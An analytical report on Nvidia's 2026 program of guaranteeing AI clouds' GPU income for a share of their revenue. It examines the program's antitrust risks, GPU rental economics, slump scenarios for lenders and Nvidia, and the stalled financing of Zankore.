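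The amount of control Nvidia wanted irritated some potential partners. Some Nvidia employees also told current and potential customers that the program could attract antitrust scrutiny, and that it was a sensitive question how far Nvidia could dictate the way its customers do business. Staff don't usually share legal worries with companies they are negotiating with. These employees may have been seriously concerned, or may have found the issue a convenient explanation for a delay.

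Money could be another reason for the pause, since Huang and Kress had reportedly begun to question the return on some deals two or three weeks earlier. Nobody has reported which concern mattered more.

Nvidia responded that the model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand." Tom's Hardware called this a denial in its headline, *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, but Nvidia denied only that the program had ended, which the Journal had not claimed. It did not address whether it had put individual deals on hold, insisted on approving customers or heard antitrust concerns from its staff. Nvidia could also truthfully say that its model "continues to evolve" if it were rewriting the terms.

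It is still unclear whether the paused deals resumed. Neither Nvidia nor the press seems to have said that they did, or that the approval condition changed. The program itself survived. Kress said in November that Nvidia would earn its return through a revenue share, according to DoNews, and Sharon AI still counted Nvidia's guarantee in its contracts.

Nvidia's AI cloud agreements fell by $4 billion between July and October, which is consistent with a pause in negotiations that lasted into the fall. A pause would stop the total from growing but would not by itself reduce it, because the total presumably never included unsigned deals. The drop is also consistent with cloud companies becoming less keen to join the program.

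### How a guarantee could shut out rival chipmakers

Antitrust authorities mainly care whether a dominant company keeps competitors out, so the effect on AMD, Google and other AI chip designers matters more than the irritation of a few clouds. Nvidia could exclude those competitors most directly by guaranteeing a cloud's income only if the cloud promises not to buy anyone else's chips.

OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia's equipment at the Ohio campus in exchange for the $105 billion guarantee, according to Technopolis News. No cloud in the program is publicly known to have made a similar promise. The program supports only capacity built with Nvidia's chips, much as a carmaker might offer loans only on its own cars. It would be more serious if Sharon AI had to keep AMD's chips out of its other sites.

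Even without exclusivity, a guarantee can work like a discount that rivals have to match. Suppose a cloud is choosing between two $1 billion clusters, one with Nvidia's chips and one with a rival's, and will borrow $750 million over five years for either one. It would pay 5.9% interest, the rate CoreWeave got with Meta's backing, if Nvidia guaranteed the loan, and 10% if it bought the rival's chips. The rival would have to cut its price by about $77 million to bring the yearly loan payments down to the same level. Nvidia's actual advantage is probably smaller, because loans under the program are likely to cost more than 5.9% and Nvidia takes part of the rent. But if banks refuse to lend at all without a guarantee, even a large discount might not win the sale.

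Rivals can offer guarantees too, as AMD and Google have done. Chipmakers are to some extent competing on financing as well as on price and speed, which is good for clouds. But a startup with an excellent chip and no credit rating could not compete this way, and Nvidia's guarantees probably threaten it most.

#### Approval of a cloud's customers

The approval condition is the best documented of the possible restrictions, although the evidence comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Nvidia could use it to turn away an AI developer that was moving its models to AMD's or Google's chips, or to favor companies in which it holds shares. By late August, Nvidia had taken more than $40 billion of stakes in AI companies in 2026, according to The Next Web. During a GPU shortage, a developer that Nvidia turned away might struggle to find capacity elsewhere. Such abuse is only a fear so far. No developer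 has publicly complained of being refused, and nobody outside Nvidia and its partners knows how it decides whom to approve.

It is unclear how many clouds faced the condition. In July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *How to Price a GPU Loan*, described Nvidia's objective as broadening access to computing power, and they understood that a cloud could choose any customer. Nvidia may have offered different terms to different clouds, or asked for more control once negotiations began. The Journal described some of the irritated companies as potential partners, so some may never have signed a contract containing the condition.

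Outside the program, Nvidia has also reportedly tried to influence which customers clouds serve. In November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies under new contracts. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia passed on the rule verbally, through its sales force and regional teams, and had never imposed such a limit before. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

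US policy readily explains the reported cap, since Washington has been trying to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. The cap is therefore weak evidence about whether Nvidia wants to harm AMD. But a cloud that turned down the guarantee could still face the cap, so Nvidia evidently doesn't need the program to influence its customers. If Nvidia gives such instructions orally, a cloud's published contracts may not reveal them.

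#### Access to a cloud's sales data

To collect a share of revenue, Nvidia must be able to check what a cloud earns. A single audited figure each quarter might be enough. Nvidia could also ask for each customer's name, price and contract length, which would show which developers were growing and what they could afford to pay. It could then raise its chip prices where clouds were most profitable, or offer a better deal to a developer about to switch to a rival's hardware.

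No public information shows what participating clouds have to report, and in Reuters' summary, the Journal's sources did not mention sales data as a problem. The concern would be greater if Nvidia competed with these clouds for customers. Its own service, DGX Cloud, struggled to attract customers and now mainly meets Nvidia's internal needs, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition*. TechRadar also reported speculation inside the company that Huang had been reluctant to expand the service because he feared losing cloud companies as chip buyers.

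Nvidia could still learn the prices of many competing clouds, and it earns more when those prices rise. A supplier can legally urge its customers to charge more, as Huang did in October, and there is no sign that the clouds agreed on prices. But if Nvidia passed one cloud's prices to another, antitrust lawyers would examine the program much more closely.

### What US and EU authorities would have to prove

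Dominance is legal in both the United States and the European Union, so an authority would have to prove both that Nvidia is dominant and that it misused its position. By most estimates, Nvidia has well over 70% of sales of AI accelerators, the chips that include its GPUs, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. US courts have often inferred monopoly power from a share of that size where newcomers face high barriers, and EU courts presume dominance at 50%. Nvidia could dispute how an authority defines the market, for example by arguing that it should include chips that Google makes for its own use, but dominance would probably still be easier to prove than misuse.

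In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding competitors rather than by having a better product. An antitrust authority would need evidence that Nvidia had harmed competition as a whole. If it had that evidence, Nvidia could offer a legitimate business reason for its conduct, and the authority would have to rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

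Section 3 of the Clayton Act, which deals more specifically with exclusivity, prohibits a seller of goods from requiring the buyer to avoid a competitor's goods if this may substantially lessen competition. A court would ask how much of the market the contracts close to rivals, and US courts have seldom condemned exclusive contracts that close off less than about 30% or 40% of it.

The program falls far short of that. It might support sales worth 3% to 6% of Nvidia's annual revenue. If Nvidia has about 80% of the market, the program would cover roughly 2% to 5% of AI accelerator sales, even if every participating cloud promised to buy only from Nvidia. An authority could argue that clouds unable to finance their own purchases form a separate market, where the program's share would be much higher. It would then have to explain why a chip sold to Sharon AI is in a different market from the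 same chip sold to Amazon. A more promising case would combine the program with the Ohio campus and Nvidia's stakes in its customers.

Under US law, a condition that lets a supplier approve its buyer's customers is not illegal in itself. In 1967, in a case about Schwinn bicycles, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that had sold its goods could not restrict whom the buyer resold them to. That rule would have been a problem for Nvidia, which sells its GPUs outright and reportedly still wants a say in who rents them. But the Court abandoned the rule ten years later in a case about Sylvania televisions, and judges now weigh the harm from such a restriction against its benefits. The authority would have to show, for instance, that Nvidia used its approval condition to punish developers for working with AMD.

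EU law is somewhat stricter with dominant companies. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits them from abusing their position, and the courts hold that they have a special responsibility not to weaken the remaining competition. An authority can act against conduct that is capable of excluding competitors, even if no rival has left the market yet.

The European Commission's case against Intel shows how hard it can be to prove that a chipmaker's deals with its customers shut out competitors. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for giving rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had not adequately shown that the rebates could exclude an equally efficient competitor, and the EU's highest court upheld that ruling in 2024. Intel's rebates openly depended on how much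 a customer bought from it, and nobody has shown that Nvidia's guarantees to clouds have a similar condition.

Location would further complicate a case. Sharon AI's capacity is in Australia and Firmus's is in Indonesia, so US and EU authorities would need to show an effect on their own markets or, in the US case, on American exporters. AMD, which exports chips from the United States, could plausibly qualify. Australian competition law might be a more natural starting point for Sharon AI's contract, because it covers conditions on whom a buyer may resupply if those conditions substantially lessen competition.

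### Innocent reasons for the conditions

Nvidia's conditions could also be ordinary caution. Banks limit what their borrowers may do, and insurers ask factories to install sprinklers. Nvidia has promised Sharon AI as much as $4.9 billion, so it would have good reason to object if Sharon AI rented GPUs to customers that were unlikely to pay. Nvidia said of its wider plan to attract private lenders that it wanted to maintain "disciplined risk exposure" while others supplied the capital. Checking who rents the GPUs would also help Nvidia avoid export-control problems.

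Risk doesn't explain Nvidia's preference for small customers very well, though. If Nvidia only wanted to avoid paying on its guarantee, it would want Meta to rent the whole site for six years, because startups often depend on the same venture investors and could run short of money together.

The preference fits Nvidia's stated purpose better. In July, before the Journal's sources complained, Nvidia wrote publicly that the hardware was for AI startups, businesses and software companies. Without a restriction, a cloud could take the guarantee and then sign a single hyperscaler, since one large contract is easier to manage than fifty small ones. Nvidia would then have put its credit at risk for a project that could have found a lender without the guarantee.

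Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this outcome, because it wants to depend less on hyperscalers. If they could rent all the new capacity too, they would become even more powerful customers. Spreading GPUs among smaller firms would limit that power and could also increase competition between AI developers. Nvidia may benefit from the preference without harming anyone else, although a court would want to know why it needed a veto over each customer. A limit on how much one tenant may rent would also spread the GPUs, and it would leave the choice of tenants to the cloud.

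Also in Nvidia's defense, the program is optional, as Tom's Hardware reported when it began. A cloud that dislikes the conditions can look for another guarantor or buy the GPUs without one. CoreWeave can realistically do so because it can borrow against its own contracts. But Nvidia says it wants to help new clouds that no bank will finance, and they have less choice.

Clouds would also be under pressure to accept Nvidia's guarantee if, during a chip shortage, Nvidia delivered first to those that had accepted it. There is no evidence that it did this. If the Journal's account is right, some potential partners felt able to object to Nvidia's demands, so Nvidia could not dictate terms to all of them.

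### Investigations of Nvidia

No regulator is known to be investigating the program. When the pause became public in August, The Next Web reported that no regulator had opened an inquiry or seemed about to. A few days later, LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) warned that Nvidia's financing of AI clouds could expose it to an antitrust suit.

Authorities are examining other parts of Nvidia's business, some of them closely related. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department investigation that began under President Biden. The department has also been looking at Nvidia's arrangement with the chip startup Groq, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table lists these inquiries and the French one.

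| Authority | What it is examining | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers | Under way in November 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Whether Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders, in a $20 billion deal, to avoid a merger review | Under way in September 2026 |
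| US Justice Department | Whether buying Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would let Nvidia harm rivals | Asking questions in October 2026 |
| French competition authority | Developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software, and its investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave | Near the end in July 2026 |

The French case is the most relevant to Nvidia's relationship with AI clouds. It followed a September 2023 raid on Nvidia's French offices. In a 2024 report on the AI market, the French competition authority listed "the risk of abuse by chip suppliers" first among its competition concerns, according to heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*. The investigation began well before the program, but officials are similarly asking whether Nvidia's financial ties to AI clouds strengthen its hold on a market it already dominates.

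The investigators must now decide whether to issue formal objections or close the case, GDN Online reported in July. Nvidia can contest any objections, and a separate panel then rules on the case, which often takes a year or more. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $42 billion based on the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2027, though authorities usually impose much less. The panel could also order Nvidia to change how it does business, or accept Nvidia's binding promise to do so. For AI clouds, new limits on the conditions Nvidia may attach to its support would probably matter more than a fine.

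The Justice Department seems further from a decision. *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026) reports that two US officials told Semafor in November that an antitrust investigation was aimed directly at Nvidia, but there was no sign that criminal charges were planned against the company or Huang. The department is already asking whether Nvidia pressured its buyers, so it could examine the program without opening a new case. It could then demand the contracts, and messages between Nvidia's sales staff and the clouds, and find out which customers Nvidia had refused to approve and why.

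## Would outside demand cover the guarantees, and who loses if it does not?

In late 2026, AI clouds could rent out new GPUs for several times what Nvidia appears to have guaranteed. Sharon AI's minimum averages about $2.33 per GPU-hour, while B300s, from the same generation as Sharon AI's chips, were renting for more than $10. The program would cost Nvidia nothing at those rents. But Nvidia's promises run from 2027 until at least 2031, so the cost depends on what the chips earn once they are several years old and newer ones are on the market.

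### GPU rents in 2025 and 2026

Rents rose for most of this period, even for old chips. Nvidia put the median on-demand price of an H100 (the price without a long commitment) at about $2.00 an hour in October 2025 and $2.70 in June 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals at AI clouds was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost much more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives November 28 prices for the B200 and B300.

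| Chip | Date | Type of price | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2025 | One-year rental | 1.70 |
| H100 | March 2026 | One-year rental | 2.35 |
| H100 | October 2026 | Index of completed rentals | 2.74 |
| H100 | October 2026 | Median advertised price | 3.53 |
| B200 | Earlier in 2026 | Range of reported prices | 5.30–7.05 |
| B200 | November 2026 | Implied price | 9.52 |
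| B300 | Summer 2026 | Sharon AI's five-year contract | 4.16 |
| B300 | November 2026 | Implied price | 10.85 |

Different types of price are not directly comparable. In one week of October, the median advertised price of an H100, based on only 36 listings, was 29% higher than the index of completed rentals. The B300's price fell by 5.7% in a single week of November.

Sharon AI's contract at $4.16 is more useful for judging a six-year guarantee than the November price of $10.85. The market rose between the two dates, but the contract price is also lower because it covers five years, including later ones when the chip will be worth less. Rents on similar contracts could fall by 44% before reaching Sharon AI's guaranteed average.

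The H100's history shows that a fall of that size is possible. Some clouds charged as much as $8 an hour for an H100 during the first rush for AI chips in 2023, but by late 2024 it was widely available for around $2. If Nvidia had guaranteed $2.33 an hour for H100s, it would have faced payments in October 2025, when a one-year rental cost $1.70 an hour, but not five months later, when the price had risen above $2.33. A GB300 is much faster than an H100 and should rent for more at the same age, but a four-year-old H100 earned more than $2.33 only because of a shortage that lenders could not have predicted a year earlier.

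Nvidia's own output could end that shortage. In the October quarter, it sold $47.5 billion of data center products to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, almost three times as much as a year before, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It had also started shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and EconoTimes reported that Nvidia expected revenue to grow by another 75% in fiscal 2028. Many of the new chips will compete for tenants with chips whose income Nvidia has guaranteed. Demand could grow even faster than supply, as it did in 2026, but high rents during a shortage don't show what will happen once more chips are available.

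### Use rates and large customers

Few AI clouds publish what share of their GPUs is rented out. Nebius, a competitor of CoreWeave, told investors in late 2025 that it had sold all its available capacity. Rising rents also suggest strong demand, because a cloud with many idle GPUs would struggle to charge more. But take-or-pay contracts can temporarily hide weak demand, and a cloud may not find out that its customers rented more than they needed until the contracts come up for renewal.

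CoreWeave said in November 2025 that a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed its contract early, at a price within 5% of the original. This is a good sign for the later years of a guarantee, but it is only one contract, and CoreWeave chose to publicize it.

A few customers also account for much of the demand. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and the two largest customers together provided 77%, according to CoreWeave's listing documents. Parekh names Nvidia as the second-largest, under a $1.3 billion deal to rent back its own chips. CoreWeave has since become less dependent on Microsoft, but contracts with OpenAI and Meta made up about two-thirds of its $55.6 billion backlog in September 2025. At Sharon AI, two unnamed customers account for $2.27 billion of the $4.7 billion in contracts with customers other than Nvidia.

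The program is meant to bring in smaller tenants, which would reduce this dependence. But they would mostly sign shorter contracts, so the cloud would have to renew them or find new customers several times before the guarantee ended.

### How long GPUs keep their value

Nvidia argues that its chips earn money for much longer than skeptics assume. Its main example is the A100, introduced in 2020, which customers still use commercially and reserve for several years at a time. Nvidia says the chip's economic life is extending "toward a decade" because software updates let old chips do more work and many customers can use the same hardware.

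The A100 example shows that clouds can still rent out a six-year-old GPU, but Nvidia did not give the rental price. A GPU that rents for a small fraction of its original rental price may not earn enough to repay a loan, even though it is still in use. A guaranteed minimum price protects the cloud against that fall in rents, and Nvidia bears the cost.

Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented hardware, can keep older GPUs useful after newer ones appear. Ornn, which publishes indexes of GPU rents, compared eleven open models with eight closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. The cheapest suitable open model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. Running open models on rented GPUs reduced the cost further, to between $0.12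 and $0.35 per million tokens of output.

Those costs assume the GPUs are busy all the time. If they were busy half the time, the cost per token would double, although it might still be lower than a closed model's. Older chips attract this work largely because they are cheap to rent, so the argument is stronger for a long working life than for high rents.

Companies spread the cost of hardware over the years they expect it to last, a practice called depreciation, but they disagree about how long that is. CoreWeave uses six years for its servers, Meta five and a half, and Nebius four. In 2025 Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Michael Burry argued that November that the real figure was two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

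The choice of depreciation period can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose the invented cloud with 10,000 GPUs paid $500 million for its cluster. In the good year described earlier, it kept $211.1 million of revenue and spent $30 million on power, space and staff. Its profit before interest would be about $98 million with six-year depreciation but about $14 million with three-year depreciation, which is less than the interest on its debt. The cash is the same in both cases, so a lender cares less about the accounting than about rents in the fourth and fifth years.

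Burry's estimate looks too short for the H100, which was still earning $2.74 an hour four years after its introduction. Jensen Huang also misjudged the chip when he joked in March 2025 that nobody would take the previous generation for free once Blackwell shipped in volume. Both made their judgments before the shortage, and one unusually strong year is not enough to show how long GPUs last.

Resale prices would be a more direct test, but companies mostly sell used GPUs privately. A rough calculation shows how much resale value depends on rents and use. At $2.74 an hour and 80% use, an H100 earns about $16,200 a year after $3,000 of running costs. A buyer who expected two more years of those earnings and wanted a 15% annual return could pay about $26,000. At $1.50 an hour and 50% use, the same buyer would pay less than $6,000. A lender that seized GPUs during a slump would therefore recover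 much less by selling them.

### A slump in the invented example

The invented cloud normally rents out 90% of its hours at $3 each, and Nvidia guarantees it $109.5 million a year. Suppose it can rent out only half of its hours, at $1.50 each. Its revenue from customers falls by 72%, to $65.7 million. If Nvidia's guarantee is a top-up, Nvidia pays the $43.8 million needed to reach the guaranteed amount.

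Suppose also that the cloud borrowed $350 million of the $500 million at 9%, repayable in five equal annual payments, and that its shareholders put in the other $150 million. The table shows one year of the slump, in millions of dollars.

| | Without the guarantee | With the top-up |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| Nvidia pays | 0 | 43.8 |
| Power, space and staff | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Left for lenders | 35.7 | 79.5 |
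| Loan payment due | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Shortfall | 54.3 | 10.5 |

The shareholders lose first. The cloud needs about $123 million from customers to cover its running costs, its debt payments and Nvidia's 20% share of revenue above the floor. The shareholders' profit shrinks to zero as revenue falls to that amount, and if revenue falls further, they have to put in more money or let the cloud default.

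The lenders lose money next, before Nvidia pays anything. When revenue is between $123 million and $109.5 million, the cloud can't make its full loan payment, but revenue is still above the floor. If the shareholders refuse to cover the shortfall, the lenders lose up to $10.5 million a year. Nvidia then absorbs any further fall in revenue. With a slightly higher floor of $120 million, the lenders would lose nothing as long as the guarantee held, and Nvidia would start paying as soon as the shareholders' profit was gone.

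The order of losses changes again if Nvidia pays for unsold capacity and sales to other customers count toward the half that Nvidia did not guarantee. Nvidia would then owe the full $109.5 million, and the cloud would take in $175.2 million. After paying its costs and its lenders, the cloud would have about $55 million left for shareholders during a slump. Who loses first, and how much, therefore depends on undisclosed contract terms.

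#### What Nvidia would lose

Five years of this slump would cost Nvidia $219 million in top-ups. If it had sold the 10,000 GPUs for $40,000 each and kept 75% after production costs, it would have made $300 million. It would still be $81 million ahead, but it would have done better selling the chips to a customer that needed no guarantee.

Nvidia has less margin for losses on Sharon AI's deal. Paying about 28% of the $4.9 billion guarantee would erase Nvidia's estimated gross profit on the hardware, unless it could use the GPUs itself.

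A top-up also gives the cloud little reason to look for customers during a slump. While its revenue is below the floor, each extra dollar from a customer reduces Nvidia's payment by a dollar, and the cloud has to pay for the electricity to serve that customer. Nvidia could require the cloud to make a reasonable effort to rent out its GPUs, but that would be hard to enforce. This problem gives Nvidia another innocent reason to want a say in how clouds run their business.

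#### What lenders would lose

How much the lenders recover depends heavily on how long the guarantee lasts. Suppose that the slump starts in the first year and continues, that the lenders accept whatever the cloud can pay, and that they add unpaid interest to the debt. After five years, the cloud would owe them:

- about $325 million without a guarantee
- about $154 million with a three-year guarantee
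- about $63 million with a five-year guarantee.

A sixth year of guaranteed income would repay the rest. If the loan had run for six years from the start, the annual payment would have been $78 million, which the cloud could have made even in the slump.

Nvidia has started to offer shorter credit support in exchange for a smaller share of revenue, according to Parekh. That limits what Nvidia can lose when the chips are old, but it leaves lenders with the risk in those years, which are the hardest to predict. They will probably respond by lending less or asking for faster repayment.

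The lenders also need the cloud to stay in operation. Nvidia's 2025 order from CoreWeave applies only if CoreWeave delivers the service as agreed. If the new contracts have a similar condition, a cloud that went bankrupt and switched off its machines would lose the guarantee when its lenders needed it most. Lenders to large projects usually ask for the right to bring in another operator and keep the contract in force. Nvidia has not disclosed whether its agreements allow this.

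### Why many clouds could fail together

Colette Kress told analysts in August that "risk is limited," Parekh reported, citing The Information. She repeated that someone else could use the chips and argued that even several large defaults would not force Nvidia to pay everything at once.

Finding another user for the chips is realistic if one cloud fails while GPUs are scarce, but not in a general slump, when every cloud has GPUs to spare.

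Suppose Nvidia had spread its $32 billion of agreements evenly over ten clouds, and each had a 10% chance of needing its full guarantee. Nvidia's average cost would be $3.2 billion whether or not the failures were related. But the chance of it owing the full $32 billion would be one in ten billion if the failures were independent, and 10% if a single slump caused them all. An insurer faces the same problem when it covers many houses on one floodplain.

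The real agreements are probably less evenly spread. In June Nvidia agreed to support Firmus's purchase of server racks worth an estimated $15 billion, according to Parekh. The size of the guarantee is unknown. If it was close to $15 billion, Firmus and Sharon AI together made up more than half of the $36 billion that Nvidia reported in July. Nvidia would then be exposed to ordinary mistakes at one or two young companies as well as to a general slump.

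Clouds could fail together because their customers often depend on the same venture investors and the clouds themselves depend on the same lenders. If AI companies spend about 70% of what they raise on computing, as Kress estimated, a $100 billion fall in their funding would cut that spending by about $70 billion. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, privately blamed younger clouds such as Firmus for hurting the industry's reputation, Parekh reported. By then, Firmus and Lambda had each pulled or postponed plans to go public. Trouble at one company may therefore make it harder for a cloud with good customers to refinance its debt.

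Losses could also spread beyond banks. According to Dina, Nvidia has talked to insurers about loans backed by AI chips. With more lenders, each would bear a smaller share of the losses, but all the loans would depend on the same rents.

Nvidia's losses in a slump would also depend on when it came, because Nvidia's commitments are conditional on the clouds' other financing. If lenders withdrew in early 2027, some projects would never be built and Nvidia would owe nothing on them. By 2029, the clouds would have bought the chips and met Nvidia's conditions, so a shortage of tenants then would cost Nvidia more.

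### The commitments beside Nvidia's cash flow

Nvidia could easily pay the guarantees out of its current income. In the six months to July 2026, it generated $69.9 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment. The next table compares the commitments Nvidia listed that month with a full year of free cash flow at the same rate, about $140 billion. Dollar amounts are in billions.

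| Fiscal year | AI cloud agreements | Share of free cash flow | Supplies and manufacturing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 | 4% | 87 |
| 2029 | 8 | 6% | 88 |
| 2030 | 7 | 5% | 6 |
| 2031 | 6 | 4% | 5 |

Kress is right that the commitments would not all come due at once. Even if no participating cloud found a tenant, Nvidia would owe at most $8 billion in any of these years. It had $56.6 billion of cash and easily sold investments in July, more than enough to cover all the agreements.

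Nvidia's free cash flow varies a good deal. It fell from $48.6 billion in the April quarter to $21.3 billion in the July quarter because of higher taxes and slower payments from customers. Nvidia returned nearly $26 billion to shareholders that quarter, more than its free cash flow, and borrowed $25 billion by issuing bonds. It reported returning another $28.1 billion in the October quarter. In a slump, it could stop buying back shares, which would free far more money than the guarantees require.

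The guarantees would come due when Nvidia was earning less. AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses provided 44% of its data center revenue in the October quarter. If sales to these customers fell by half, Nvidia would lose about $24 billion of revenue and $18 billion of gross profit every quarter. One quarter's lost profit would be more than twice the largest annual bill for the AI cloud agreements.

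Nvidia would also have to pay for supplies it might no longer need. As of July, it had committed to spend $88 billion on supplies and manufacturing capacity in fiscal 2029, eleven times its commitment to the AI cloud agreements for that year. Its total supply commitments grew from $279 billion in July to $390 billion by October, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia might be able to delay or renegotiate some of those purchases, but memory makers would face the same slump.

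In fiscal 2023, before the AI boom, Nvidia's free cash flow was only about $3.8 billion, so an $8 billion bill would have been a serious problem. A return to that level seems very unlikely, and even a 75% fall from the 2026 rate would leave about $35 billion a year. The program alone is therefore a modest threat to Nvidia, and the larger danger is the fall in sales that would accompany such a bill.

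### Whether Nvidia has paid anything yet

The EconoTimes report that Nvidia had made no guarantee payments by late October probably doesn't cover the program, because it refers to the guarantees capped at $118 billion, and Nvidia lists the AI cloud agreements separately.

Nvidia had probably not paid any significant amount under the AI cloud agreements, since its July schedule showed nothing due before fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

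The lack of payments therefore shows only that the guarantees have not yet been tested. The first useful evidence should come during fiscal 2028, when Nvidia expected up to $6 billion to fall due. If Nvidia pays much less because clouds have found other tenants, that would support its case. But a low figure could also mean that projects were late or were never financed, so outsiders would need to know how many of the GPUs were running and who was renting them.

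## Does the program give smaller clouds and startups more access to GPUs?

Nvidia said in July that the program would make computing power available to startups, researchers and regional companies that had trouble financing it. For that to happen, a cloud has to raise money it could not have raised alone and then rent the GPUs to those customers. By early December 2026, the evidence on whether clouds had done the first was mixed, and there was almost none on the second.

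### Zankore, the third known participant

In September 2026, the Indonesian company Zankore became the third cloud to join, announcing 100 megawatts of Nvidia systems under a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model," Nvidia's phrase for the program. Its backers are the mobile operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the Qatari telecom group Ooredoo, Nokia and Nvidia itself. Ooredoo owns 49% and is committing an initial $800 million over five years, according to Fortune (2026).

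Zankore was about a month old when five international banks agreed to lend it up to $3.1 billion. Sharon AI had raised its money by selling shares and convertible notes, so Zankore's appears to be the first large bank loan publicly tied to the program. The banks were attracted by Indosat as well as by Nvidia's promise. Indosat already had the land, power connections and finances for a project of this size, as Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*.

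But Zankore has not received any of the money. The banks planned to sell parts of the loan to other lenders, a step called syndication, by the end of October, but still had not done so in December. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal (2026) gives three reasons for the delay in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*. Nvidia's guarantee lacked final terms that satisfied the lenders, Zankore had not approved the financial model they needed, and a new US rule required a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia.

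Nvidia was supposed to pay for up to 100 megawatts of unsold capacity for six years. A small change in the guaranteed price could decide whether banks consider the loan safe. Suppose Nvidia guaranteed the same amount per megawatt as at Sharon AI, about $1.13 billion a year. Suppose also that Zankore borrowed the full $3.1 billion for five years at 7% and spent $210 million a year on running costs. If it found no tenants, its cash after running costs would be about 1.2 times its loan payments, a little short of the 1.3 banks usually want. A guaranteed price 5% higher would be enough. The real figures may be quite different, but a lender can't do this calculation until it knows the price.

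The export license is a separate problem. Since November 19, exporters have needed one to ship certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them to China. Zankore's lenders are considering what would happen if the government delayed, denied or withdrew a license, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia's guarantee would help little if a cloud couldn't get GPUs, because it protects against a lack of tenants.

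Firmus's Batam campus is also in Indonesia, so it presumably needs licenses too. The three known participants have announced about 530 megawatts under the program, and only Sharon AI's 72 megawatts are outside the listed countries.

Nvidia has not said how many other clouds it expects to sign up or whether they will all get the same terms, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026). The guarantee it has discussed for Nscale's data center may fall outside the program, and The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* describes that deal as unsigned. The guarantee would help Nscale, a young cloud, borrow, but Anthropic would get the computing power. At 460 megawatts, the site would be nearly as large as the three participants' projects combined.

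### Raising money in the fall of 2026

Other AI clouds also had plenty of customers but struggled to raise money. In November, CoreWeave and Nebius both said that demand for computing power exceeded what they could deliver (Sirois, 2026, *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*). Huang told CNBC that demand was strong in the industry but AI clouds had difficulty raising capital (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing*).

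Some AI clouds took short-term loans while they waited for better conditions. Nebius borrowed from Citi for 364 days in October, when investors in riskier bonds were waiting for the US midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). GPUs cannot earn back their cost in a year at ordinary rents, so Nebius will probably have to replace that loan with a longer one. Nscale had $5.5 billion of debt when it filed for a stock market listing in November, and it wrote in the filing, "We will require additional capital to fund our business" (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*).

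Clouds could still borrow if a strong company stood behind the loan. In August, Lambda raised about $1 billion of private debt for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). The table shows how much the backer affects borrowing rates, using data from *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Most are effective rates, which include both interest and fees.

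| Borrower | What the lenders rely on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026 loan | Meta's contract | 7% |
| SpaceX, December 2026 GPU lease | SpaceX's own credit | 8.28% |
| CoreWeave, two more recent loans | CoreWeave's guarantee | 9% and 11% |
| CoreWeave, July 2023 loan | CoreWeave's guarantee | 15% |
| Fermi, a data center developer | Power equipment, with no binding tenant contract | 12.3–16.9% |

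These rates support Nvidia's argument that a weaker company can borrow more cheaply when a stronger one promises to pay. They don't show that lenders will treat Nvidia's promise to pay for unsold capacity like Meta's promise to pay for all of it. Zankore's rate was 3.3 percentage points above the benchmark for dollar loans, which seems low for such a new company, but so far only the original five banks have accepted that rate.

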